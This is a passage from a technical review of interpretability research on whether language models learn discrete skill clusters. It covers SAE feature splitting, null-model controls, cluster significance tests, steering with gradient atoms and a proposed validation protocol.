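3. Split each cluster in two with k-means, using only that cluster's own activations.
4. Repeat the split until there are 2,048 clusters, which takes five rounds.
5. Assign each of the 25 million activations to the nearest of the 2,048 final clusters. Its broader clusters follow from its place in the tree.

Some branches are easy to interpret. The first 64 clusters include ones for adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster split first into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into four clusters that the researcher labelled objects, spaces, concepts and groups.

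The verb cluster did not split sensibly, and forms of "to be", such as "is" and "was", ended up on both sides. The researcher warns that other splits also put the same words on both sides or isolated a single word. Some fine distinctions were still meaningful. For example, one of the original 64 clusters produced several clusters for the word "in", including one for "in" after a verb, one for medical contexts and one for the start of a sentence.

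The write-up discusses only a handful of the tree's 1,984 splits, so readers cannot tell whether the nouns or the verbs are more typical. K-means will split any cluster in two, and a reader can often find a label for each half. In a fairer test, people would label a mix of real halves and random halves of the same clusters without knowing which were which.

Step 5 also allows a partial test of nesting. An activation's nearest final cluster may descend from a broad cluster whose centre is not the nearest of the original 64. If this happens often, the borders between broad clusters are already breaking down at the finer level. The write-up doesn't report how often it happens.

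The researcher also tested whether the clusters were coherent. In each trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 clusters. The model had to pick the set from the single cluster, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Over 500 trials for each level of the tree, it was right about 97 per cent of the time, and it did nearly as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048. For the features of an SAE trained on the same layer, it was right only about 79 per cent of the time.

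The gap between clusters and SAE features is probably not a fair measure of their quality, as the researcher acknowledges. The snippets were the 20 best examples of each cluster or feature. A top-level cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so its snippets were the top 0.01 per cent. Each of the SAE's 65,536 features had only about 39 candidates, so its snippets were roughly the top half and included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret.

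The results provide little evidence about hierarchy, because a decoy made of 20 snippets from 20 different clusters is easy to spot. Objects can be told apart from a random mixture of drug codes, verbs and place names even if the border between objects and spaces isn't real. Testing that border would require decoys from the neighbouring branch. The scores were also close to the maximum at 64 clusters, which left almost no room for finer clusters to do better.

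Finally, the researcher replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with one pointing towards the centre of a cluster, keeping its distance from the overall average the same. The write-up gives two examples. In one, the prompt ended with "import java", which the model would normally have continued with the name of a Java package beginning with "java". When the replacement used a cluster for package names beginning with "org", the model continued with "org" packages. In the other, the prompt stopped mid-sentence after "was", and the model started a new sentence when the replacement used a cluster for full stops.

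The two examples show that some cluster centres can influence the model's output, but not how many can. Both clusters were at the finest level, so the examples don't show whether the broader clusters above them correspond to anything the model uses.

### Skills that need other skills

Michaud and colleagues concede that quanta might depend on one another, and they mention earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who arranged language model skills in a hierarchy and used it to choose training data. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) includes dependence in a mathematical model by assuming that a network acquires a skill only after learning all its prerequisites at the level below. This is not a finding about real networks.

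*On the creation of narrow AI*, by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, uses an extended version of the parity task to test dependence directly. In each of four simple subtasks, the network must determine whether the sum of a separate group of four bits is odd or even. In a composite subtask, it must do the same for all 16 bits. The team trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on all five subtasks in equal proportion, and another 40 on the composite subtask alone. Within 2 billion samples, 27 of the first 40 learned the composite subtask. None of the other 40 did, even though all their samples were composite.

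The first layer probably computes the four simple answers and the second combines them, so the network never has to learn a 16-bit parity from scratch. Networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite subtask less often (19 out of 40) and much more slowly. But they did better than networks trained on the composite subtask alone, so combining answers across layers can't explain the whole benefit.

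When the team removed the simple skills, the composite one disappeared, which is strong evidence that it depends on them. The order of learning would have been much weaker evidence, because a fixed order can appear even when no skill needs another. In the original parity task, the subtasks are independent, yet networks learn them roughly in order of frequency. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses a model in which the skills don't interact to predict when a two-layer network will learn each subtask. Its explanation for the order is that the parameters useful for common skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones.

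The team calls its task "fairly contrived" and points out that people often train good narrow models on narrow data. It also found that a clear hierarchy in the task need not produce one in the network. Some networks learned two composite skills, each built from its own three simple skills. The team removed as many neurons as possible while keeping one composite skill recoverable with a little retraining. Often, part of the other skill was recoverable too, so the two shared neurons. The amount of overlap depended heavily on the random seed. If language models behave similarly, clusters based on shared parameters could show different hierarchies in different training runs, even when the dependencies between skills are the same.

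For language models, the closest evidence comes from the linked clusters that Gordon and colleagues describe in Pythia-14M. They imagine a link from one cluster to another if predictions in the second often have a member of the first earlier in their context. Their main example follows an HTML tag from start to finish:

1. The opening bracket (four clusters).
2. The name of the tag, such as "div" or "span" (three clusters).
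3. Attributes such as "class" and "href", and the equals sign and quotation mark that follow them (three clusters).
4. The bracket that completes the opening tag (three clusters).
5. The symbols that begin the closing tag (two clusters).
6. The name of the tag again (one cluster).
7. The final bracket (three clusters, two of which also appear in step 4).

This makes 17 clusters, an example of how finely even a small model divides a single task. The repeated name has its own cluster, which fits the idea that the model handles it differently from the first one. Two of the clusters appear at both ends of the sequence, so the links form a network rather than a tree.

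However, the links reflect the structure of the text at least as much as what the model has learned. A closing tag follows an opening tag in any valid web page, regardless of the model. Gordon and colleagues illustrate the links but don't measure their strength. Measuring it would require a baseline, since almost every prediction in a long text has a comma somewhere before it. To show that one skill depends on another, a researcher could disrupt the model's handling of opening tags and check whether it fails to close them.

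### Whether features split or recombine

Most evidence on how units change with granularity comes from comparing SAEs of different sizes. Researchers noticed early on that a feature in a small SAE often splits into several in a larger one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters. If every feature split this way, the features would form a tree.

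Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a messier pattern in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where canonical units are a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction probably carried new information, while one that worsened it probably duplicated something already there. Cosine similarity predicted a feature's effect fairly well, so they counted a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

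Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 (43 per cent) counted as novel, meaning that they had no parent in the smaller, 768-feature SAE. Some of the rest were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller SAE, but others closely resembled several at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them.

Training an SAE to use few features at a time encourages it to combine them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE with six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The feature for blue squares then has two parents, blue and square.

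The team looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one with 49,152 features. The second SAE described each direction as a sum of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini could match a feature to the descriptions of its parts 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so they did not capture much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives the right set of units, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

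One reply is that the training method causes the trouble. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a related problem called absorption, where a broad feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. In one small model, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once the SAE had a separate feature for that name. Their solution trains several nested SAEs. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536, so the early features have to stay general.

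In tests on Gemma-2-2B using features for the first letter of a word, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE, and each letter needed one feature on average instead of three. But reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

The method imposes the order from general to specific, so that order is no more evidence of a hierarchy in the model than a tree built by repeated splitting is. The absorption result is better evidence, because the test uses first letters, which are not specified in the SAE's training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the nested design doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run. The same caution applies to other designs that aim to learn hierarchical features, such as *Tree SAE* (2026),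 and to some described in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) that learn explicit links between parents and children.

Splitting is also poor evidence against a hierarchy. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this kind of learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a broad feature can disappear from the SAE even though the model still represents it. Inferring a hierarchy from splitting can also be a mistake. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an SAE can favor split features even when the data have no levels. That review discusses a report of splitting in GPT-2 but found no study showing that the resulting features have separate causal roles.

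The strongest challenge to Leask and colleagues comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, called atoms, and prove that larger SAEs should then recover more of them, starting with the most common. Small SAEs may mix several atoms, but larger ones should separate them, and broad features that vanish should eventually return as SAEs grow.

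They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, using the same cosine threshold of 0.7. The larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as the smaller ones and added many narrow ones. K-means clusters of the same data just became smaller as K increased, because a broad cluster can't exist alongside the narrower ones inside it in any partition.

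They also tested three known hierarchies: places, biological species and the first letters of words. The two largest SAE sizes recovered every level best. With 512 features, one feature activated on at least 88 per cent of the words starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the best feature for the letter "a" still activated on all the "ah" words, but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the others, which now had their own features. In the largest SAEs, the general feature for "a" returned.

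These results are partly compatible with those of Leask and colleagues. A larger SAE can keep many of a small SAE's features and also have many new ones, so 70 per cent persistence and 43 per cent novelty do not conflict. But the two groups disagree about which features are basic. Leask and colleagues break down the features of a large SAE into parts resembling those of a small one, whereas Peng and colleagues break down the features of a small SAE into parts resembling those of a larger one. For instance, one of Peng and colleagues' smaller SAEs had a feature that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and their largest SAE had separate features for these.

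The number of features active at once may explain part of the difference. In the GPT-2 SAEs, it stayed between about 35 and 44 at every size. Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 in their smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. When they used the higher number in the smaller SAEs too, the dip in the "a" feature disappeared, so they suspect that much of feature splitting comes from allowing too few active features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested a penalty on activity in a parity task with three subtasks. With a strong enough penalty, the number of features levelled off as the SAE grew, but with a weak penalty it kept rising. The first study suggests allowing more activity and the second suggests penalising it more, but in both, the model's apparent granularity depends on a training setting.

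Peng and colleagues also found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest SAE for one embedding model, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The pairs come from features that tend to be active on the same texts. Since nearly any text about Coltrane is also about jazz, this overlap shows that the model represents both levels, but not that it needs one to work out the other. Embedding models don't predict the next token, so the result may not carry over to skills.

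### Which kind of hierarchy has support

Order of learning is the best-supported relation between skills but the least informative, because differences in frequency can produce it. Dependence between skills exists in at least one artificial task. It is plausible in language models, and the HTML clusters are a good place to look for it, but nobody has yet shown that disrupting one cluster's mechanism makes another fail.

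The evidence suggests that, at least in embedding models, broad and narrow features exist side by side rather than forming a single tree. Einstein, for example, belongs under both scientists and Germany, but a tree would allow only one of these placements. Different seeds or similarity measures could easily lead to different placements, so the hierarchy would look unstable even if the model represented both connections every time. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual SAE features can change with the seed while the space they span stays much the same, so a family of skills may be more stable than any particular way of dividing it.

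## Tests that could separate found clusters from imposed ones

A clustering method could return tidy, readable clusters even from input that has no structure. Researchers can check for this by running the method on a null model, which is data or a network built to lack the structure in question. If those clusters look just as good, then tidy clusters from the real model are no evidence that it has learned anything.

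### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model at the start of training.
- The trained model with random numbers in place of all its parameters, drawn to match the average and spread of each original set of weights.
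- The same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding tables left in place.
- The trained model with random noise in place of each token's vector, and new noise every time the token appears.

The noise version was a negative control, because the model never received a consistent signal for any token. The team trained each SAE on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 of its features. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used that explanation to judge whether marked tokens in texts activated the feature.

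In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Random networks did relatively worse at the smallest sizes.

One possible reason is that a random network passes on the structure of its input. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the feature values, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random layer W turns x into WDz, which changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the features. Some of them are easy to describe even though the network didn't learn them. For example, one feature in the untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "trainers", and one in a randomised version responded to "small".

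Heap and colleagues did separate trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Some features in the trained networks were active on many different tokens and still easy to explain.

Testing an untrained model matters for QDG because most of its clusters each contain predictions of a single token. Nobody appears to have run this test. An untrained Pythia gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss is about 10.8 nats and no token would fall below QDG's threshold of 0.1. A researcher would have to reuse the tokens that the trained model predicts well.

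In *From Topic to Transition Structure*, Dury (2026) clustered the output of a small trained network and, as a control, the output of an untrained version. The network, which was not a language model, took vectors describing the meaning of 50-token passages from 9,766 books and learned to give similar outputs to passages that appear near each other. Dury then used k-means to sort 25 million passages into 100 clusters, with labels such as "direct confrontation and negotiation".

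| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that passed the quality filter | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Average cosine within clusters | 0.378 | 0.473 |
| Average number of books per cluster | 4,508 | 8,553 |
| Average share of a cluster from its largest book | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The filter only required clusters to draw on enough different books, so it could not be used to distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. The untrained network's clusters were tighter, as measured by cosine similarity.

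The untrained network's clusters were spread evenly over books, which Dury takes as confirmation that the network imposes no meaningful structure. But the clusters may still have had meaning, because the network adds its input to its output and so could pass on the topics in the original vectors. When Dury clustered those vectors directly, using 2,000 books, the average cosine was 0.493 and each cluster drew on about 95 per cent of the books, compared with 88 per cent for the untrained network. Training clearly changed the clusters, but checking only whether they were tidy would not have revealed the change.

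### Why readability is weak evidence

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version for Gemma-2-2B, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This SAE's features scored 0.88 for readability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also did as well as the ordinary SAE at causal editing, which tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

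That version is still partly learned, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change. Fixing the directions completely lowered the editing score from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Fixing what activates each feature instead left only about 30 per cent of features with readability scores above 0.7. Learning therefore helps, but features can score highly without moving far from random directions.

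Judges may also find a cluster coherent only because of how its examples were chosen. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, clustered solutions to maths problems by the activity and gradients inside eight models. Two language models, acting as judges, found a shared method of reasoning in 82 and 77 per cent of clusters, compared with 6 and 11 per cent of control sets. However, each cluster's examples were the five solutions nearest its centre, while each control set had five random solutions from other clusters. Solutions that lie close together tend to be alike even when the data form a continuum. A fairer control would use the five solutions nearest to a randomly chosen one.

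An explanation's content can be more informative than its score. When Gerasimov and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the explanations of SAE features, it predicted which features were stable across seeds with 88 per cent accuracy. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. A cluster is therefore more promising if its explanation describes the context rather than only spelling.

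### Null models from weak to strong

The choice of null model can change a conclusion. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models give very similar answers to creative prompts. The original evidence was that pairs of answers to the same prompt often had a cosine similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated prompts had a median of 0.11. But when Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, the median was at least 0.70, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained.

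For skill clusters, there are at least five useful null models. Their order is rough, because each keeps something that another removes.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of tokens | Number and sizes of the clusters | Scores that come from cluster sizes alone |
| One featureless cloud | Average and covariance of the vectors | Clusters cut from a continuum |
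| Groups with the same predicted token | The predicted token | Clusters that ignore the context |
| Untrained model | The text and the architecture | Clusters that need no learning |
| Model trained on shuffled text | Architecture, training method and word frequencies | Clusters that don't depend on word order |

**Random sets** are the easiest baseline to beat. ARI already includes this comparison because it averages 0 for shuffled partitions. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) reports that repeated k-means clusterings of GPT-2's vocabulary scored far above 0, which shows only that they agreed more than shuffled partitions would.

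Goudarzi and colleagues compared each of their 40 clusterings with 200 random partitions that had the same cluster sizes. Their clusterings had a better silhouette score every time, and they concluded that the clusters were real. But k-means looks for compact clusters, so it should beat random partitions even on data without groups. For example, cutting evenly spread heights into ten equal bands gives an average silhouette score of about 0.54. The maths clusters averaged 0.20, though the two scores aren't directly comparable because high scores are easier to get when the data lie on a line.

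A better test also puts the random sets through every later step. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with groups of SAE features. Thirteen real groups passed the geometric screening and were selected for detailed study, while only three random groups passed. If there were as many random candidates as real ones, about three of the 13 could have passed by chance.

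**A featureless cloud** consists of random vectors from one bell-shaped distribution with the same average and covariance as the real ones. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, uses such clouds to test claims about vectors for single words. For a statistic T, such as a measure of how separate the clusters are, the result is

(T(real) − average of T over the clouds) / standard deviation of T over the clouds

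and Quigley requires a difference of about 3 or more.

Featureless data used for comparison must have the same covariance as the real data. In the susceptibilities that Gordon and colleagues measured for 32 components, one direction had 71 per cent of the variance. Splitting a Gaussian cloud in half removes 2/π, or 64 per cent, of its variance along the direction of the split. Two k-means clusters would therefore remove about 45 per cent of the total variance from a featureless cloud elongated to this degree, but only 2 per cent from a round cloud in 32 dimensions. A single elongated cloud could easily look like two groups if it were compared with the round one.

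Quigley found that real word vectors had a local dimension of 26 to 27, compared with 61 to 71 for point clouds with matched covariance, so the word vectors have structure beyond their covariance. But a ratio that others had used as evidence of tree-like geometry was within two standard deviations of the clouds' average.

**Grouping predictions by token** uses no information about the model, so it can serve as a null. A researcher can test against it by shuffling the cluster labels among predictions of the same token. Each cluster then keeps the same number of "and" predictions, for example, but they come from random contexts. If two methods agree just as well after this shuffle, the predicted token alone explains their agreement.

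Goudarzi and colleagues compared two clusterings with the problems' topic labels. Clusters based on the wording of the solutions had an ARI of 0.38 with the labels, while clusters based on the models' internals had 0.10, so the internal clusters were not just topics. An ARI between the two clusterings would show more directly how much of the internal grouping a researcher could get from the text.

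**An untrained model** can be a useful control even though readable features sometimes appear in it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the raw dimensions of three models. In untrained versions of two of them, the unsupervised search found none in 200 attempts. In the third, it found one in 200, and that one made no sense. The result of this control therefore depends on the method and on what counts as a success.

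Researchers should test several untrained models, since a single one might produce a pattern by chance. *Perturbation* (2026) compares seven untrained copies of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and finds no common pattern among examples that share no tokens. This result fits the idea that much of the apparent structure in untrained networks comes from repeated tokens.

**Training on shuffled text** removes the relation between words and their contexts. When Quigley retrained word vectors this way, at most 13 per cent of the gap in local dimension remained, so most of the gap depended on which words occur together. But in one type of word vector, shuffled text reproduced 91 per cent of another apparent sign of structure, a curvature measure of how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap. Dury shuffled the order of passages in a pilot with 2,000 books. The network's ability to recall associated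 passages fell by 95 per cent, but Dury didn't report what happened to the clusters.

Fully shuffled text may be too weak a control, because a language model trained on it can learn little except how common each token is. Artificial text that preserves how often one token follows another would be a stricter control. If clusters appeared only with real text, those frequencies alone could not explain them.

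### Significance tests for clusters

Statisticians have turned the comparison with featureless data into formal tests. Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced the gap statistic in 2001. Let W(K) be the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres when there are K clusters. Then

Gap(K) = average of log W(K) over featureless data sets − log W(K) for the real data

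The gap measures how much further W(K) falls in the real data than in featureless data. The usual rule picks the smallest K whose gap is at least as large as the gap for K + 1 minus an allowance for simulation error. The rule can pick K = 1, which means there is no evidence of separate clusters.

SigClust, from 2008, tests a single split. It uses k-means to split the data into two clusters and calculates the sum of squared distances to the cluster means as a fraction of the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. It then does the same for many samples simulated from a single Gaussian distribution with a similar covariance. The p-value is the share of these samples that split at least as well as the real data. Because the test also clusters the simulated samples, it avoids the unfair comparison with random partitions.

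Nobody appears to have published either test for skill clusters. Both tests would suit the 1,984 splits in the tree of Qwen activations. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 99 of these splits would pass by chance if none were real, so the analysis would need to correct for the number of tests.

Passing such a test would not prove that there are separate groups, because a single lopsided cloud of points can also differ from a bell-shaped one. With hundreds of thousands of tokens, even a slight difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than the p-value.

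Ruling out a particular number of clusters is also easier than finding the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a claim that models' metaphors about time form just two clusters. Across 12 topics, a mixture model with a penalty for extra clusters found 22 to 41, HDBSCAN found 6 to 17, and the eigengap rule found 4 to 23. These results count against two clusters but don't establish another number. When a language model labelled the metaphors by content, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river and the rest fell into many smaller groups.

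### Steering with gradient atoms

An intervention changes something and measures the effect, so it can reveal more about a mechanism than similarity can. Rosser used a version of Gemma-3 4B fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, with 2.2 million adjustable parameters. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each training document.
2. Compress the gradients to 6,800 dimensions and rescale them, so that the directions in which the loss changes fastest don't dominate.
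3. Describe each gradient as a sum of a few directions out of 500. These directions are the atoms.
4. Convert an atom back into a change to the model's parameters, and add or subtract that change.

Rosser measured an atom's coherence as the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only five atoms scored above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. Several skills appeared more than once. Three of the 50 most coherent atoms were for correcting grammar, and five were for writing code. A higher sparsity penalty made the atoms narrower. A typical atom covered about 2,500 documents at a penalty of 0.01 and about 100 at 0.1.

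Rosser then steered the model with five atoms, using 100 test questions for each. The table gives the share of responses showing the behaviour. The highest and lowest figures come from ten attempts, at five strengths in each direction.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Without steering | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
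| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is impressive, especially because Rosser found the atom without searching for lists. The decreases are weaker evidence, since a damaged model would also stop writing lists or answering yes or no. Rosser reports that the model became incoherent at high strengths of the yes/no atom.

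The comparison is with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how often a random direction of the same size would have a similar effect. Some steering is also guaranteed by the mathematics. Let v be the average gradient of any group of documents. If we change the parameters by −ηv, where η is small, the group's average loss changes by about

−η|v|²

which is always a reduction. For 20 gradients of length 1 with an average cosine of c, |v|² is 0.05 + 0.95c. With c = 0.103, as for bulleted lists, it is 0.148. For 20 unrelated documents it is 0.05, about a third as much. Atoms aren't exactly average gradients, but the same problem could affect them.

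Testing on new examples helps, because a direction made from unrelated documents should not reliably affect the model's behaviour on them. Rosser's questions were new, so the bullet atom passes this check. But the experiment measured only the behaviour each atom was supposed to control, so it doesn't show whether the bullet atom also changed code or grammar, or whether bullets and numbered lists are two skills.

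As a stricter baseline, Cho and colleagues steered with features from a random answer in the same cluster instead of the central one. The correlation between the strength of steering and its effect was 0.10 to 0.22, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the central answer. The central answer represented its cluster better, but the centre of an arbitrary region would probably also represent it better than a random point. The researchers caution that a successful intervention doesn't guarantee the identified features are unique.

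Goudarzi and colleagues prompted models to solve the same problem by different methods and checked whether the solutions moved to different clusters. This happened for 60 to 96 per cent of problems, while paraphrasing usually left the cluster unchanged.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28 per cent of paraphrases changed cluster. If each of three prompts for one problem had that chance of moving, the three would fail to share a cluster a little over 60 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed rate of 64 per cent. The evidence is better for Qwen2.5-7B, where the same calculation gives 41 per cent and the observed rate was again 64 per cent.

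### Harming one cluster and sparing its neighbours

A sharper test would disable the parameters tied to one cluster. If the cluster was found rather than imposed, this should worsen predictions inside it but not equally similar ones outside it. Goudarzi and colleagues suggest a version of this test as a next step, but nobody appears to have run it on skill clusters from a language model.

Because k-means assigns each token to its nearest centre, a token outside a cluster can be as close to that cluster's centre as a token inside it. Suppose one token is at a distance of 5 from the centre of cluster A and 7 from the centre of B, so it belongs to A. Another is also 5 from A's centre but 4 from B's, so it belongs to B. If A matches a distinct mechanism, disabling that mechanism should harm the model's prediction of the first token much more than the second. If the border between A and B is an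 arbitrary cut through a continuum, the harm should depend mainly on distance from A's centre and be about the same for both tokens.

One test is to choose which parameters to disable using half of a cluster's members, then compare the rise in loss on the other half with the rise on examples outside the cluster. The outside examples should have the same predicted tokens and similar starting losses. Disabling an equal number of random parameters of similar size would show how much of the rise comes from general damage.

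The change also has to be large, such as setting parameters to zero, because the gradients already determine how a tiny change affects each loss. If QDG's own gradients define "equally similar", a small step along the cluster's average gradient would affect members and outsiders almost equally whatever the model had learned.

### A combined protocol

No published study combines these checks. The following protocol is a proposal that puts them together:

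1. **Fix the tokens.** Choose them before clustering and use the same ones for every method and model. Include many contexts for each predicted token, and hold half of the contexts back.
2. **Vary one choice at a time.** Start from one set of settings, then change only K, the seed, the similarity measure, the layer or parameters, the training run or the model size.
3. **Score each change.** Use ARI when K stays the same and chance-corrected containment when it differs. Also report which individual clusters reappear.
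4. **Repeat the procedure on every null model.** Report the raw difference from each null as well as the number of standard deviations.
5. **Compare methods that share no input.** Count a cluster as a candidate only if it appears with more than one kind of evidence.
6. **Test the held-out tokens.** Assign them to the existing clusters, cluster them again from scratch, and compare the results.
7. **Intervene on the candidates.** Check whether disabling a cluster's parameters harms its held-out members more than matched outsiders.

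Step 5 rules out some tempting comparisons. For one layer at one position in the text, the gradient of the weights is the product of the incoming activation, a, and an error signal, δ, passed back from the output. For two predictions,

cos(gradients) = cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(δ₁, δ₂)

Activation similarity is therefore part of gradient similarity, so the two methods are guaranteed to agree to some extent. Loss histories and the final model's activations would be a better pair to compare. Both still depend on the same text, so this comparison also needs the null models.

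An invented example shows how much a null can change the result. Two methods cluster the same 10,000 tokens, made up of 200 predicted tokens in 50 contexts each. Both split each predicted token's contexts into clusters of 27, 16 and 7. The ARI between them is 0.45, which looks good for 600 clusters.

Now shuffle the contexts among each predicted token's three clusters, separately for each method. The results contain no information except the predicted token and the cluster sizes, but their ARI averages 0.40. The agreement beyond the predicted token is

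(0.45 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.08

where 0 is the agreement from the predicted token alone and 1 is perfect agreement. Different shuffles would change the ARI by only about 0.001, so the extra 0.05 is very unlikely to be an accident. The methods do agree about context, but only slightly.

### A version for overlapping skills

Someone who thinks that most tokens depend on several skills could object that real skills might fail any test based on partitions.

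The tests can use soft membership instead. Give token i a weight u_ik for each skill k, and define the overlap between tokens i and j as

s_ij = Σ_k u_ik u_jk

The 5 in the numbered LaTeX list from the earlier example could have a weight of 0.5 for continuing sequences and 0.5 for LaTeX conventions. Its overlap would then be 0.5 with a token that depends only on sequences, and the same with one that depends only on LaTeX.

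Researchers could compare the overlaps from two methods across pairs with the same predicted token, without matching the skills one to one. The overlaps also don't change if one method's axes are a rotation of the other's, as may happen with the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied.

The null models are still necessary. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares trained and untrained versions of two models. At the middle layers, CKA, a standard score for comparing tables of similarities, was higher between the untrained versions than between the trained ones. A score based on shared nearest neighbours gave the expected result, with three to six times as much agreement between the trained versions as between the untrained ones. Soft memberships should therefore pass with a neighbour-based score as well.

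Individual axes are more informative than stable overlaps about whether the skills are discrete, since a continuum could also produce stable overlaps. If each skill is needed for only some tokens, the same axes should reappear across seeds. A featureless round cloud has no preferred axes, so they should change with the seed.

Interventions can also test whether skills overlap. If they do, disabling either the sequence skill or the LaTeX skill should harm the prediction of the 5 in the LaTeX list. In an ordinary numbered list, only disabling the sequence skill should harm the prediction of the next number.
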